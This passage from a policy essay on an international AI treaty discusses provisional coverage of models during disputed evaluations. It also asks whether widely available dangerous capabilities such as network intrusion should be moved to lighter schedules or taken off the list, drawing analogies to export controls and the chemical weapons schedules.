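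The model should stay covered while the referee reviews the disputed score. For an unreleased model, this extends the standstill on release. If hospitals or companies already depend on the model, shutting it down over a disputed score could do more harm than leaving it running for another month. In that case, the developer could keep serving existing customers with all safeguards on, but could not publish the weights, add customers or continue training.

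Provisional coverage would give rivals a reason to start disputes, so each party should have a limited number of challenges a year and pay for the ones it loses. The referee also needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which provisional coverage ends. Days when the host government withholds access should not count toward the deadline. Otherwise, the government could end provisional coverage of its company's model by stalling.

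### When an ability becomes common

The list of covered models will grow every year. Suppose a treaty covers models that can break into a typical company network, and after three years anyone can download twenty models that do it. Restricting a twenty-first model would protect almost nobody, but its developer would still bear the full cost of complying, and testers would have less time for newer dangers. The US government faced a similar problem with computer exports in the 1990s and kept raising its limits as ordinary computers reached them.

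There is a strong case against removing an ability for this reason. Once an ability has spread, restricting one more model is less useful, but the ability is no less dangerous. CFCs were in refrigerators and spray cans around the world when governments agreed to restrict them, and their wide use was part of the problem. A removal rule would also give a company that wanted its best model off the list a reason to publish a weaker one with the same ability, or encourage others to, and then argue that the ability had become common.

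It is also hard to establish that an ability is "common." A free model might break into a network only after an expert has spent a week building tools for it, while the covered model does it for any teenager who asks. Both would count as having the ability, but lifting the restriction on the covered model would let many more people use it. If the parties lifted the restriction by mistake and the developer published the weights, they could not bring the model back under control.

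The chemical weapons schedules offer a middle option between full coverage and removal. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few uses except as weapons, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses widely, and the strictest rules apply only to Schedule 1. A treaty could likewise move a common AI ability to a list with lighter rules, where developers would still report their models and keep their safeguards but would no longer need a licence.

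Removing a model from the list entirely makes sense only when the danger it poses has shrunk. That can happen with hacking, because companies repair the weaknesses that older models exploit. Testers could rebuild their simulated networks each year to match current defences, and a model that could no longer break in would come off the list. A model that can help with a known pathogen should stay on the list unless vaccines, treatments or controls on materials have made the pathogen much less useful as a weapon.
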